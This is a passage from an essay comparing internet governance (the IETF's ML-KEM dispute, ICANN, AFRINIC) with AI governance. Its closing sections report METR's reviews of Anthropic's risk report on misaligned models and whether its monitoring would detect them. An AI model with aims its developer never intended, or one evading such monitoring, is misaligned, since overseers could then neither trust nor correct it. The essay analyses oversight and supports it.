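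Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer, thinks this gives up a safeguard that adds little overhead. A hybrid connection stays secure as long as either of its two methods remains unbroken, as Connolly's draft also states. Supporters replied that ML-KEM has no known basic flaw and that anyone who prefers hybrids can keep using them. Some government buyers require ML-KEM on its own and want a stable document to cite. Bernstein suspects worse motives. His blog series opened by asking whether an attacker can simply buy the standardization of weakened cryptography, and it reached cr.yp.to's *NSA and IETF, part 9* (2026) in August.

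| Date | Who decided | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 15, 2025 | Working group chairs | Rough consensus to adopt the draft |
| October 1, 2025 | IESG | No process failure by the area directors, and no direct ruling on adoption |
| Late 2025 | A reviewer acting for the IESG | Agreed with the chairs about adoption |
| December 2025 | Working group chairs | No consensus to publish, after a first last call |
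| After an appeal of April 24, 2026 | IAB | Appeal denied |
| July 19, 2026 | A working group chair | Rough consensus to publish, after a third last call |
| By early November 2026 | IESG | Draft approved and waiting for the RFC Editor |

Bernstein got several hearings, and people with an obvious conflict mostly stood aside. Bernstein (2025) notes in *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* that two of the group's chairs made the adoption decision without the third, Deirdre Connolly, who is the draft's author. The two security area directors took no part when the IESG considered his complaint about them.

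Most of these hearings were about whether somebody had followed the rules, not whether the objectors were right. In the IESG's *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), the steering group declined to address adoption directly. After Bernstein appealed again, the IESG (2025) decided that the chairs' finding deserved an evaluation on its merits. The IAB later felt it had to explain its own denial. According to its clarification, which appears in the mailing-list thread *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, the IAB had not found the chairs' decision to adopt outside their discretion, which falls well short of endorsing the decision.

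Nearly everyone in the dispute was tempted to count supporters and opponents. On July 2, 2026, Lee (2026) urged readers of a cryptography list to weigh in before "the vote" closed. Someone replied in the same thread that the IETF doesn't vote and that the chairs could ignore dozens of people who joined in July to post their opposition. According to Resnick, chairs can disregard newcomers who only repeat a position, but they have to address a new technical problem even if the person who raises it then disappears.

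In a parallel dispute about using the post-quantum signature method ML-DSA alone, Bernstein also counted, listing 14 objectors and 37 supporters. He understood that one objection was later withdrawn, which leaves 74 percent in favor. The 1998 rules don't settle whether 74 percent is enough, and Resnick would consider that the wrong question and ask whether the group had answered the objectors. "You can still use hybrids" is a real answer for an engineer setting up a server, but a weaker one for somebody who expects government purchasing to push everyone else toward ML-KEM alone.

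If unanswered objections can stop a draft, control of the mailing list matters. The TLS group's chairs restricted Bernstein's posting, and he accuses them of censoring dissent. The reply to Lee defends the restriction on the grounds that Bernstein repeatedly refused to follow the rules for IETF lists. Both claims could be true, since a participant can be disruptive and also have an objection that the group would rather not discuss.

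The appeals bodies also tightened their filing rules during the dispute. The IESG published requirements for the format of appeals in October 2025. In February 2026 the IAB began requiring every appeal to name the decision, the grounds and the remedy sought (IAB, 2026). These requirements are modest, and volunteers who handle long appeals have good reason to set them, but the people who wrote them were also the ones whose decisions Bernstein was contesting.

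The draft that the IESG approved is informational, and its entries in the official list of TLS methods are marked "N" in the column for recommended methods. This means that the IETF has made no statement about whether they are suitable. Joseph Salowey and Sean Turner, the two chairs who found consensus to adopt the draft, had written that definition in a separate RFC, which is a small example of how many roles a few veterans can hold in one group. Despite objections, the IETF agreed to publish instructions for using ML-KEM alone, but engineers who consult the list will not find it recommended.

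### What carries over to AI

Engineers can settle many IETF arguments by implementing the draft. If two programs that follow it can't exchange data, the draft is wrong, however senior its author. The TLS dispute lasted so long partly because running code couldn't settle it. ML-KEM works today, and the disagreement is about whether somebody will break it later. Decisions about releasing frontier models often involve the same difficulty. Testers can show that a model can attack a hospital's network, but if they find no such ability, they may only have missed the right prompt. Releasing the model to find out would risk the harm that the decision is meant to prevent.

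People who distrust an IETF standard can also decline to use it. An administrator who agrees with Bernstein can configure a server to refuse standalone ML-KEM. This makes the chairs' discretion tolerable, because others can ignore the document that results from a bad call. The hospital has no comparable setting to protect it from a model that another company released.

Appeals are a problem for a similar reason, since nobody can recall a downloaded model the way the IAB can undo a decision. Arguments over the ML-KEM draft lasted about a year and a half, while hybrid connections kept working. An appeal against the release of a dangerous model would have to come before the release, or at least be resolved within days.

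The lottery would be easier to adapt to AI. A public draw from a list of qualified people could replace the companies' own choice of auditors under the September accord, and RFC 3797 shows how outsiders could check the draw. But the list would be short, and many people on it would have worked for one of the six companies or might hope to. A limit like the IETF's two people per employer would be harder to apply to past or future employers.

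AI companies could also borrow the duty to answer objections. In the invented laboratory, the chief scientist doesn't have to give reasons for consenting. A rule based on Resnick's would require a written answer to each open technical objection before a release, so a majority couldn't simply override an evaluator who complained that nobody had tested the model on pathogens. This works at the IETF because its mailing lists are public, so anyone can judge the answers. Some answers about a frontier model would explain how to misuse it, and the company could legitimately keep those private. Someone outside the company would then have to read them on the public's behalf, with roughly the discretion of an IETF chair.

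## ICANN: turning one person's authority into an institution

An administrator who dislikes an IETF standard can decline to use it, but the internet also depends on a few lists that everyone has to share. The engineer Jon Postel maintained the most important ones for more than twenty-five years. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, took over his work in 1998. Postel's memo explaining how he handed out domains was a few pages long, while a printout of ICANN's *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2022) is 208 pages.

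### A list kept on trust

To reach a website ending in .org, a computer first has to find the servers that list .org names. Their location is in the root zone, the master list of top-level domains such as .com, .org and .fr. In 1998, thirteen root servers gave out copies of the root zone. Network Solutions, a company, ran the "A" server, which held the master copy, under an agreement with the National Science Foundation. The other twelve servers copied their data from it. Anybody could publish a rival list, and several people did, but a domain missing from the main root zone was invisible to nearly all users.

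Postel began keeping lists of network names and numbers as a graduate student at UCLA, on a Defense Department research contract. In a 1972 memo he suggested that the network needed a "czar (me?)" to hand out one kind of number. He took the work to the University of Southern California when he moved there, and it became known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). He decided which top-level domains to create and chose the people who ran the country domains. Under the rules he published in 1994, a country's domain went to the first competent applicant whom local users accepted, and people who disagreed had to negotiate.

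The limits of this authority were unclear even to the people involved. In 1997 PGP Media asked Network Solutions to add about 530 new top-level domains. Network Solutions said it needed instructions from IANA, and PGP Media sued. IANA then denied having any authority over Network Solutions and said it couldn't create domains without a consensus in the internet community. The National Science Foundation settled the question by telling Network Solutions not to add any.

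### The redirection of January 1998

On January 28, 1998, Postel emailed the operators of the other root servers to ask them to copy the root zone from a machine at IANA instead of from Network Solutions. The data would be identical, so users would notice nothing. Simon (2002), in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked?*, reproduces the message, in which Postel called the change "a small step" toward IANA editing and publishing the root itself. Tech Monitor reported at the time that five servers had switched to the IANA machine, while the Internet Hall of Fame says eight. If enough operators had kept following his machine, Postel could have added new domains without Network Solutions.

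Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, was about to publish a plan for reorganizing the system when he phoned Postel and told him to undo the change. John Gilmore, who sat on the Internet Society's board with Postel, remembers the message as "Put those back or you'll never work on the Internet again". Gilmore's account appears in a mailing-list exchange with Carpenter (2025), in *Jon Postel's papers*. Magaziner later said he had mentioned possible criminal charges, though it isn't clear which law Postel would have broken. On February 3, Postel told the operators to return to the old arrangement because the "test" was complete.

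Participants still disagree about whether it was a test. Dave Crocker, another internet engineer, maintained that Postel needed to know the root could survive if Network Solutions broke away. Gilmore says Postel was preparing to add seven domains run by a group of Network Solutions' competitors and feared the company would refuse to load them. Simon points out that the original message to operators mentioned neither a test nor a plan to reverse the change. He also says that Magaziner, in a taped interview, recalled Postel proposing to call it a test to save face. The wording of the message supports Simon's account, although Postel may well have worried about Network Solutions too.

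The operators had followed Postel because they trusted him. Antony (1998), a mailing-list participant, wrote that nobody had challenged his authority over the root until then because he had earned the operators' respect. *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (Donelan, 2003) quotes an Associated Press report in which Becky Burr of the Commerce Department objected that Postel had acted "without consultation with the United States government". According to *DNS root redirection test*, a later mailing-list message, Postel seemed surprised that Magaziner expected to be consulted about operations at all.

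The government won this argument without pointing to a statute that put it in charge of the root. It paid for Postel's work, had an agreement with Network Solutions, and helped run about half the root servers. Postel was like the subordinate in Aghion and Tirole's model, who decides nearly everything until the superior takes an interest. But nobody had formally described the government as his superior on this question, and he learned how far its power went only by testing it.

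### A corporation to replace Postel

Magaziner's group published its final policy in June 1998 through NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department. *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), usually called the White Paper, argued that domain names had become too valuable for people who were "not formally accountable to the Internet community" to add new ones ad hoc. It invited the private sector to form a nonprofit corporation with an internationally representative board and safeguards against capture by a self-interested faction. An interim board would set up elections and then step aside. The White Paper stated that it did not have the force of law, and Congress never passed a statute creating or authorizing ICANN.

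Postel and his lawyer, Joe Sims, drafted ICANN's bylaws. They and others recruited its first directors largely in private, looking for people who had stayed out of the fights over domain names. These directors were supposed to lend their reputations to an organization in which Postel would make the technical decisions. He died on October 16, 1998, before the plan was complete. *Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN)* (Burr, 1998), the government's reply to ICANN's proposal, was sent to the director of Postel's institute four days later. ICANN began without Postel, the one person already trusted by most of the people it had to govern.

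ICANN got its formal authority from contracts. The Commerce Department recognized ICANN, which then signed agreements with registries and registrars. Registries keep the list of names under a top-level domain, and registrars sell those names to the public. A company that refused ICANN's terms could lose its place in the system. Through these contracts, ICANN required everyone with a .com name to accept arbitration if a trademark owner complained, a rule that Postel had never imposed.

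ICANN was founded to carry on Postel's work. Network Solutions, which Postel had tried to bypass, resisted ICANN until the Commerce Department pressed the company into an agreement in 1999. In return, Network Solutions got a new contract from ICANN and kept the .com registry for years longer.

### Five elected directors

In 2000 ICANN let internet users elect five directors, one from each region of the world. It had planned for about 5,000 members, but 158,000 people applied and the registration system couldn't keep up. 76,502 people activated their memberships and 34,035 voted, according to ICANN (2000). Observers from the Carter Center (2000) judged the voting reasonably free and open despite the registration problems. Votes were spread very unevenly across the regions, with 17,745 cast in Asia and the Pacific and only 130 in Africa.

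North American voters elected Karl Auerbach, a critic of ICANN, to its board, and he soon asked to see its general ledger. California law gives every director of a nonprofit an "absolute right" to inspect its records, and ICANN's bylaws gave directors a similar right. ICANN's management told Auerbach that it first needed a written procedure, which took about ten months to produce. The procedure let the chief executive set conditions on what a director could see, and one of the conditions for Auerbach was that he sign a confidentiality agreement. He could appeal the conditions to a committee of the board and then to the other directors.

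Auerbach sued and won. In a tentative ruling in July 2002, *Karl Auerbach v. Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers*, a Los Angeles Superior Court judge found that the procedure unlawfully restricted his rights and that the board had apparently never adopted it. EFF's *Auerbach v. ICANN* lists the final judgment in his favor a week later. ICANN's management had used a written procedure to weaken a director's written right, but the right survived because it was also in a statute that ICANN couldn't amend.

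By then ICANN was about to abolish his seat. In February 2002 its president, Stuart Lynn, had argued in the *President's Report* (2002) that the organization spent too much effort on process and representation and too little on its job. He thought online elections would favor candidates who could recruit "a small but sufficient number of self-selecting voters". In June the board endorsed a plan to end them. Under ICANN's *Final Implementation Report and Recommendations* (2002), a Nominating Committee would pick eight of the 15 voting directors. Users would get an advisory committee, which would eventually choose more than a quarter of the Nominating Committee's members.

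Lynn's worry was reasonable. Thirty-four thousand volunteers were a tiny and lopsided sample of the world's internet users, and a company or government could have mobilized enough people to win a region. But the replacement gave ordinary users much less influence. One critic quoted in Internet News' *Directors Approve Lynn Reform* said users would become "a volunteer focus group". The board could make the change because it had the power to amend the bylaws by a two-thirds vote. It had 19 members, so five elected directors couldn't have blocked the change even if they had all voted together.

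### The government lets go

The Commerce Department kept its own check on ICANN. From 2000 it hired ICANN under a separate contract to perform the IANA functions, and every change to the root zone needed the department's approval, which it almost never refused. Other governments still objected that a single country had final authority over a global network, more strongly after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013. In 2014 Commerce offered to let the contract lapse if the internet community designed a nongovernmental replacement for its oversight. The contract expired on October 1, 2016.

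The replacement is the Empowered Community. Its five members are groups within ICANN that represent regional address registries, country-code registries, organizations concerned with generic domains such as .com, individual users, and governments. ICANN's *What Are the Empowered Community Powers?* lists nine powers. The community can remove individual directors or recall the whole board, except the president. It can reject budgets, plans and ordinary bylaw changes, inspect ICANN's records, and start an independent review.

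The community must also approve any change to the "fundamental" bylaws. According to ICANN's *Draft Bylaws Playbook* (2025), these cover ICANN's mission, its accountability mechanisms, how it selects directors, and the amendment rules themselves. A decision like the board's in 2002 to end elections would now need the community's consent. But the rule was adopted fourteen years after the elections ended, so it protects the system that replaced them.

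To reject a budget, somebody must first persuade one of the five groups to take up a petition. If a second group agrees, the community holds a public forum, and then each group decides. Rejection needs the support of four groups and no more than one objection. ICANN then runs on a caretaker budget while the board prepares a new one. Two unwilling groups can therefore prevent a rejection. Registries that depend on ICANN's decisions have strong influence in at least three of the five.

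### What independent review can fix

Someone harmed by an ICANN decision can also ask a panel of outside arbitrators whether ICANN broke its own articles or bylaws. This review originally covered only the board's conduct, and ICANN treated the results as advice. The 2016 bylaws made the panel's decisions binding and extended review to the staff's conduct. ICANN pays the arbitrators, while each side normally pays its own lawyers. A panel can declare that ICANN broke its rules, but it generally can't order ICANN to award a domain to the winner, so the board has to decide again.

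| Dispute and year of ruling | What the panel found | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| .xxx, 2010 | The board had rejected the domain in breach of its rules on neutral and fair treatment | The board approved it in 2011 |
| .africa, 2015 | The board had broken its articles and bylaws in handling an application | ICANN evaluated the application again, turned it down and gave the domain to a rival |
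| .inc, .llc and .llp, 2016 | The board had not properly examined decisions against an applicant | The applicant still didn't get the domains |
| .amazon, 2017 | The board had deferred to governments' objections without checking the reasons for them | Amazon got the domain in 2020 |
| .web, 2021 | ICANN had failed to decide whether the winning bidder broke the auction rules | The board cleared the bidder in 2023, and a losing bidder sought another review |
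| Price caps on .org and .info, 2022 | ICANN had broken its transparency rules when it removed the caps | ICANN kept the contracts without caps |

Sophia Bekele, who led the company that won the .africa review, harshly criticizes this record in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*. She writes that a review costs millions of dollars in legal fees and often leaves the winner with nothing. After winning, her company sued ICANN in California, but the courts blocked its claims because it had earlier argued for a fuller review on the grounds that it had no right to go to court. She also describes a case about .persiangulf that ended in January 2026, after $274,000 in panel fees, because the company that brought it had dissolved in 2018.

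Bekele has a personal stake, and her list leans toward the cases that support her. The winners of the .xxx and .amazon reviews eventually got their domains. Her .africa application also had a weakness that no procedural ruling could fix, since the African Union and most African governments backed the rival applicant. Still, the cost of arbitration is a serious problem. A company fighting over .web, which sold at auction for $135 million, can afford several years of it, but a small charity with a .org address can't.

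### The .org sale and the .com contract

That charity had reason to worry in November 2019, when the Internet Society announced that it would sell the nonprofit Public Interest Registry, which runs .org, to a private equity firm called Ethos Capital for $1.135 billion. ICANN had removed the cap on .org prices a few months earlier, over the objections of nearly everyone who commented. Charities and digital rights groups feared that the new owner would raise prices to pay its investors and lenders.

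The registry's contract with ICANN required ICANN's consent to a change of control. ICANN's board delayed its decision several times while opponents protested, some of them outside ICANN's offices. On April 15, 2020, California's attorney general urged ICANN to refuse. His office supervises nonprofits like ICANN, and it later supervised OpenAI's restructuring. On April 30 the board withheld its consent, saying that the deal would have ended the registry's nonprofit status and left it with $360 million of debt.

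The board might have refused without the letter, but the timing suggests that the letter mattered. A clause in the contract let ICANN stop the sale, and the protests and the attorney general gave it a reason to do so. The mechanisms added in 2016 had little effect. The Empowered Community can veto a sale of ICANN's own assets, but it had no vote on the sale of a registry that ICANN only had a contract with.

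The .com contract shows how a written right can protect a company instead. Verisign bought Network Solutions in 2000 and kept the .com registry when it sold the rest of the business. Its agreement with ICANN now runs to 2030, and ICANN must renew it unless an arbitrator or court finds a serious breach that Verisign has failed to fix, so another company can't win the registry by offering to run it for less. The Commerce Department still limits price increases under a separate agreement with Verisign, and the wholesale price reached $10.26 a year in 2024.

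Gilmore says the service costs less than a penny per name to provide, and concludes that Magaziner's reforms secured a monopoly that Postel was trying to break. Gilmore worked with the group that wanted to compete with Network Solutions, and his estimate is probably too low once security and spare capacity are included. Verisign can also fairly say that .com has been very reliable and that moving more than 150 million names to a new operator would be risky. These are arguments for giving an incumbent some advantage in a competition, but the renewal clause means there is no competition.

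### Powers that the community rarely uses

There is no known case of the Empowered Community removing a director or rejecting a budget. The Number Resource Organization (2026), which represents the regional address registries, announced that anyone could petition against ICANN's 2026 budget and plans until June 1. ICANN held a community forum ten days later, but its purpose was to discuss changes to the fundamental bylaws (ICANN, 2026). The Empowered Community approved the changes in July (Empowered Community Administration, *Empowered Community Approval Notice*, 2026). One change moved the start date of a five-year review cycle without altering the review's powers (*Follow up notice to the ASO community*).

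Earlier proposals were also fairly technical. Digital Watch's *Empowered community's cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* describes a plan to move complaints about ICANN's decisions from one board committee to another. In November 2024, the Number Resource Organization (2024) announced a vote on a more significant change, which would stop ICANN grant applicants from using its accountability mechanisms to challenge decisions on their applications.

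It is hard to tell from this whether the powers work. A board that knows the community can reject its budget may consult people early enough to avoid a dispute, in which case the threat is effective. The groups may also be reluctant to use a power that requires four of them to agree and would disrupt an organization they depend on. A better test would be a budget that most of the community openly opposed, and ICANN hasn't yet had one.

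### AFRINIC and the cost of enforceable rights

The African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC), based in Mauritius, distributes internet addresses in Africa. It is one of five regional registries in the system that Postel once coordinated. Between 2013 and 2016 it gave about 6.2 million addresses to Cloud Innovation, a company registered in the Seychelles. The addresses became very valuable as unused ones ran out elsewhere. In 2021 AFRINIC accused the company of breaking its rules, partly by using addresses outside Africa, and tried to end its membership and take back the addresses.

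Cloud Innovation argued that its agreement with AFRINIC didn't allow this, and went to court in Mauritius. A judge temporarily froze AFRINIC's bank accounts in July 2021. More lawsuits followed, some about who could sit on the board, and by 2022 the board had too few members to make decisions. In 2023 a court appointed a receiver to run the organization. An election in June 2025 collapsed in a dispute over proxy votes, and AFRINIC's members elected a board that September.

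The registry is only partly back to normal. Domain Brief's *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer* (2026) reported in August that the board had appointed Mike Silber, a South African lawyer, as chief executive from January 2027, but had needed the receiver's consent. The receiver had asked to be discharged, which Cloud Innovation opposed. Other cases challenged the board's election and asked the court to wind AFRINIC up. The winding-up petition is due back in court in February 2027, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry*. AFRINIC nevertheless held a policy meeting in Cape Town in November, with six proposals on the agenda.

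Even AFRINIC's list of members is in dispute. Williams (2026), in *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member*, reported on December 6 that the company had published an official extract to support its claim to membership and disputed the receiver's notice seeking its removal. A litigant owns some of the outlets that cover these cases, so their accounts need checking against the court orders.

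Cloud Innovation had a right to ask a court whether AFRINIC was following its own rules, and a registry that could confiscate addresses without appeal would be dangerous. But neither AFRINIC's rules nor the courts provided a quick way to settle the dispute while the organization kept working. The 2001 policy for recognizing regional registries also didn't say how to withdraw recognition from one that failed. Postel could have tried to resolve such a dispute with a few emails, though he might have had little success against a company with millions of addresses to lose.

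### Did formalizing the root work?

ICANN has now run the root for longer than IANA did under Postel, through several changes of leadership. The root kept working when Postel died in October 1998 and when the American government's contract ended. This is a strong argument for having formalized his role. If the root had still depended on operators' trust in one man when he died, Network Solutions and the American government would have been the obvious candidates to take over, and many people outside the United States would have accepted neither.

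The case against ICANN is that its written rules made existing positions harder to challenge. Verisign gained a contract that renews almost automatically, and users lost the right to elect directors. People who can spend years in ICANN's committees, often because an employer or client pays them to, have far more influence than people who only use domain names. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because Network Solutions already had its monopoly before ICANN existed. But that monopoly rested on an agreement due to end in September 1998, and the government could have opened .com to competition by letting it expire. ICANN can't do the same with Verisign's current contract.

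Both judgments are correct, but they concern different rules. ICANN's survival required a legal body that could sign contracts and replace its leaders, but not a presumptive right of renewal for .com or an end to public elections. The organizers accepted the first bargain with Network Solutions to get ICANN recognized quickly, and the board chose to end elections when it found them costly and difficult to run.

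### ICANN as a model for AI

In CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance* (February 2026), Chris McElroy, a veteran of ICANN working groups, asked what AI governance could learn from this history. Several of his questions assume that ICANN's accountability was mostly for show. Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher who serves on ICANN's Nominating Committee, disputed that in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*. He also argued that ICANN arose in unusual conditions. The American government wanted to give up control, and people wanted one shared internet, but hardly anybody wants one shared AI.

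Bekele replied with her criticism of independent review, and thought Mok was recommending ICANN as a model. Mok answered in March that he had meant the opposite. He thinks AI governance should copy ICANN's practice of including civil society from the start, but not its structure. Bekele also rejects ICANN as a model, and wants a new institution that can examine the conduct of staff as well as boards and give poorer countries a share in writing the rules.

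Mark Datysgeld pointed to a more basic problem in the comments on McElroy's article, arguing that AI has no equivalent of the root. Control of the root is powerful because everyone needs the same one, but someone who dislikes the rules for one AI model can download another, retrain it and run it privately. He suggested looking instead at whether computing power, distribution platforms or regulatory approval could become chokepoints, though he doubted that any of them would stop people from finding a way around.

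His argument is strongest for models that people can already download. The most capable models run on their developers' own computers, so the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic could cut off every user at once. Over these models, American officials hold a position closer to the one they held over the root in 1998. They can stop a release through powers never written for that purpose, and the companies can't be sure how far those powers extend until officials use them.

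## How written rules let outsiders check power

When the White House asked OpenAI to hold back a model in June 2026, OpenAI had no published rule to compare the request with. A written rule would have helped by defining what counts as a breach, but enforcing a rule also requires a record showing that a breach happened, someone with standing (a recognized right to bring a complaint), and a body that can penalize whoever broke the rule.

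Karl Auerbach's dispute with ICANN had all four links. California law gave directors a right to inspect the records, ICANN's management put its restrictions in writing, a director could sue, and a judge could overrule the management. Other cases lacked at least one link.

| Missing link | Case | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A rule that defines a breach | David Sacks's call to President Trump in May 2026 | The White House canceled the signing, but nobody had broken a procedure |
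| A record | The government's unpublished framework of August 2026 | A small developer can't tell whether officials treat everyone alike |
| Standing | OpenAI's memorandum with California | An employee who finds a breach has to persuade an attorney general to act |
| A body that can impose a cost | ICANN's removal of price caps on .org | A panel found that ICANN had broken its transparency rules, but the caps did not return |

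### Groups without formal rules

Around 1970, many groups in the American women's liberation movement took pride in having no leaders and no formal structure. Freeman (1972), in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, argues that they had informal leaders and an informal structure anyway. Friends within a group talk between meetings, consult each other before decisions, and listen to each other more than to anyone else. If the group has no other channels, information travels only through these friendships, and the friends end up running the group without planning to.

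Freeman, an activist in the movement, lists what got women into these inner circles. In the early days it often helped to be married to a man in the New Left, because such men had access to mailing lists and printing presses. Dressing the right way and having time to go to every meeting also helped. A woman with a full-time job usually couldn't put in the hours, however competent she was.

Freeman accepts that people who want to keep their influence usually try to use it responsibly, but she objects that the group can't make them do so: "Their power was not given to them; it cannot be taken away." The movement had the same trouble with the women whom journalists chose to treat as spokeswomen. It couldn't dismiss them because it had never appointed them. Some members attacked these "stars" personally, which mostly drove them away and left them even less answerable to anyone.

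Freeman doesn't expect formal structure to end friendship networks. Earlier campaigns to formalize how organizations chose people had made it harder, but not impossible, for male networks to exclude women. She thinks even a group that writes its existing elite into the rules gains something, because members can then challenge the elite formally. She also wants groups to give specific tasks to named people, make those people answer to whoever chose them, and rotate the jobs.

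The essay draws on Freeman's experience rather than systematic data, and its subjects were volunteers who could leave. But the mechanism isn't limited to small groups. The three men who phoned Trump about the executive order in May 2026 had the same kind of influence.

### Why secrecy undermines legitimate power

Freeman's complaint is practical, but Lazar (2022) argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that secrecy also makes power illegitimate, even when those who hold power use it well. On his account, good results are rarely enough to justify power over others. The powerful must also follow known rules, treat like cases alike, and face challenge and possible replacement. They also need a right to their power, which Lazar thinks comes from authorization by the people subject to it, usually through democratic processes. His publicity requirement is that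 those people must be able to find out whether the powerful meet these conditions.

Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 1,000 special litter constables at random, notifies them privately, and keeps no record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter you didn't drop. She can't prove that she is a constable, and you can't check. Lazar concludes that the town has tried and failed to give her authority over you.

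Officials meet this requirement if a reasonably competent citizen could get an explanation, and one explanation can cover a whole system of decisions. On this view, the National Security Agency could probably keep its test of frontier models classified, provided that people could learn enough about how officials use the results. The unpublished August framework is harder to defend, because outsiders don't know what it lets officials do.

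One of Lazar's real examples is Robodebt, an automated Australian system that sent debt notices to people it calculated had been overpaid benefits. It averaged their income over time, which could make someone with irregular work look overpaid. Litigation exposed the averaging rule, which the law didn't allow, and the government repaid hundreds of millions of dollars. An explanation of the system mattered so much because recipients could use it in court.

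Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the political community as a whole, since unauthorized power wrongs everybody who has a right to decide who holds it. But courts usually require a complainant to have suffered a particular harm. A citizen could therefore be entitled to know that officials exceeded their powers and still be unable to take them to court.

### Patrols and alarms

Somebody also has to look at the record. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguish two ways for Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress looks for violations by holding hearings, reading documents and studying a sample of agency actions. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy.

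McCubbins and Schwartz argue that politicians generally prefer alarms to patrols. A patrol spends much of its time on conduct that bothers nobody and misses any violation outside its sample. With alarms, the people who complain do the searching at their own expense. McCubbins and Schwartz concede that alarms serve individuals and organized groups better than the public at large.

Medieval Castellón used both methods: guards patrolled the canals, and farmers reported the thefts they saw. Amazon's researchers raised a kind of alarm about Fable 5 in June 2026, but few of the model's users have their expertise. People outside a company will rarely learn about a dangerous model that only its staff use, and an alarm comes too late if the first sign of trouble is irreversible harm. Both problems are reasons to send patrols into AI companies, which requires skilled staff and either the companies'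 consent or a law that grants access without it.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included testing their models for dangers, sharing information about risks, and protecting their model weights from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how far the companies' public documents showed they had kept their commitments.

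They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that used the original wording. For each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, they searched what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every combination separately and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the indicator described.

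The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI got 83, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Microsoft 73, while Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places. Apple had signed less than six months before the cutoff, while every other company had signed at least fifteen months before it.

The weakest area was the security of model weights, where companies averaged about 17 percent and eleven scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower number.) Companies also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34 percent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Every company published something about what its models could do, which also helps market them.

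A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that describing security measures in full could weaken them. But every weight-security indicator was met publicly by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more. High scores can also mislead. Fourteen companies got full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, in many cases because they had no models that generated either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

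The scores are therefore a better measure of what an outsider could check than of how the companies behaved. Some commitments were too vague to breach, since almost any company can claim to be "advancing privacy". The White House created no way to monitor the companies and no penalty for failing to meet the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend making commitments more precise, tailoring them to each kind of company, and having each signatory report publicly on what it has done, perhaps after six months. The September 2026 accord has dates but no such public reports.

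### Testing a company's written claims

Anthropic promised regular risk reports when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case about misaligned models (models with aims their developer didn't intend) in eight numbered claims. The second is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. A reviewer can examine such claims one at a time, which is hard to do with a general assurance that a company takes safety seriously.

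In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Because Anthropic had written its argument down, the reviewers could accept the conclusion and still reject much of the reasoning.

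The review also relied on material that the public couldn't see. Jurkovic and colleagues used Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

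METR published two more assessments on November 5, under different terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from models automating research was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This time, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything important, so readers learned that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

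*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to embed evaluators such as METR in the company, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has also disclosed informal ties of the kind Freeman described. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research center that hosts some of them.

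Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority. A supervisor can get an order against a bank that refuses to change, but METR can only publish its findings or withdraw. The doubts about METR's independence are less convincing, because it has repeatedly published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low.

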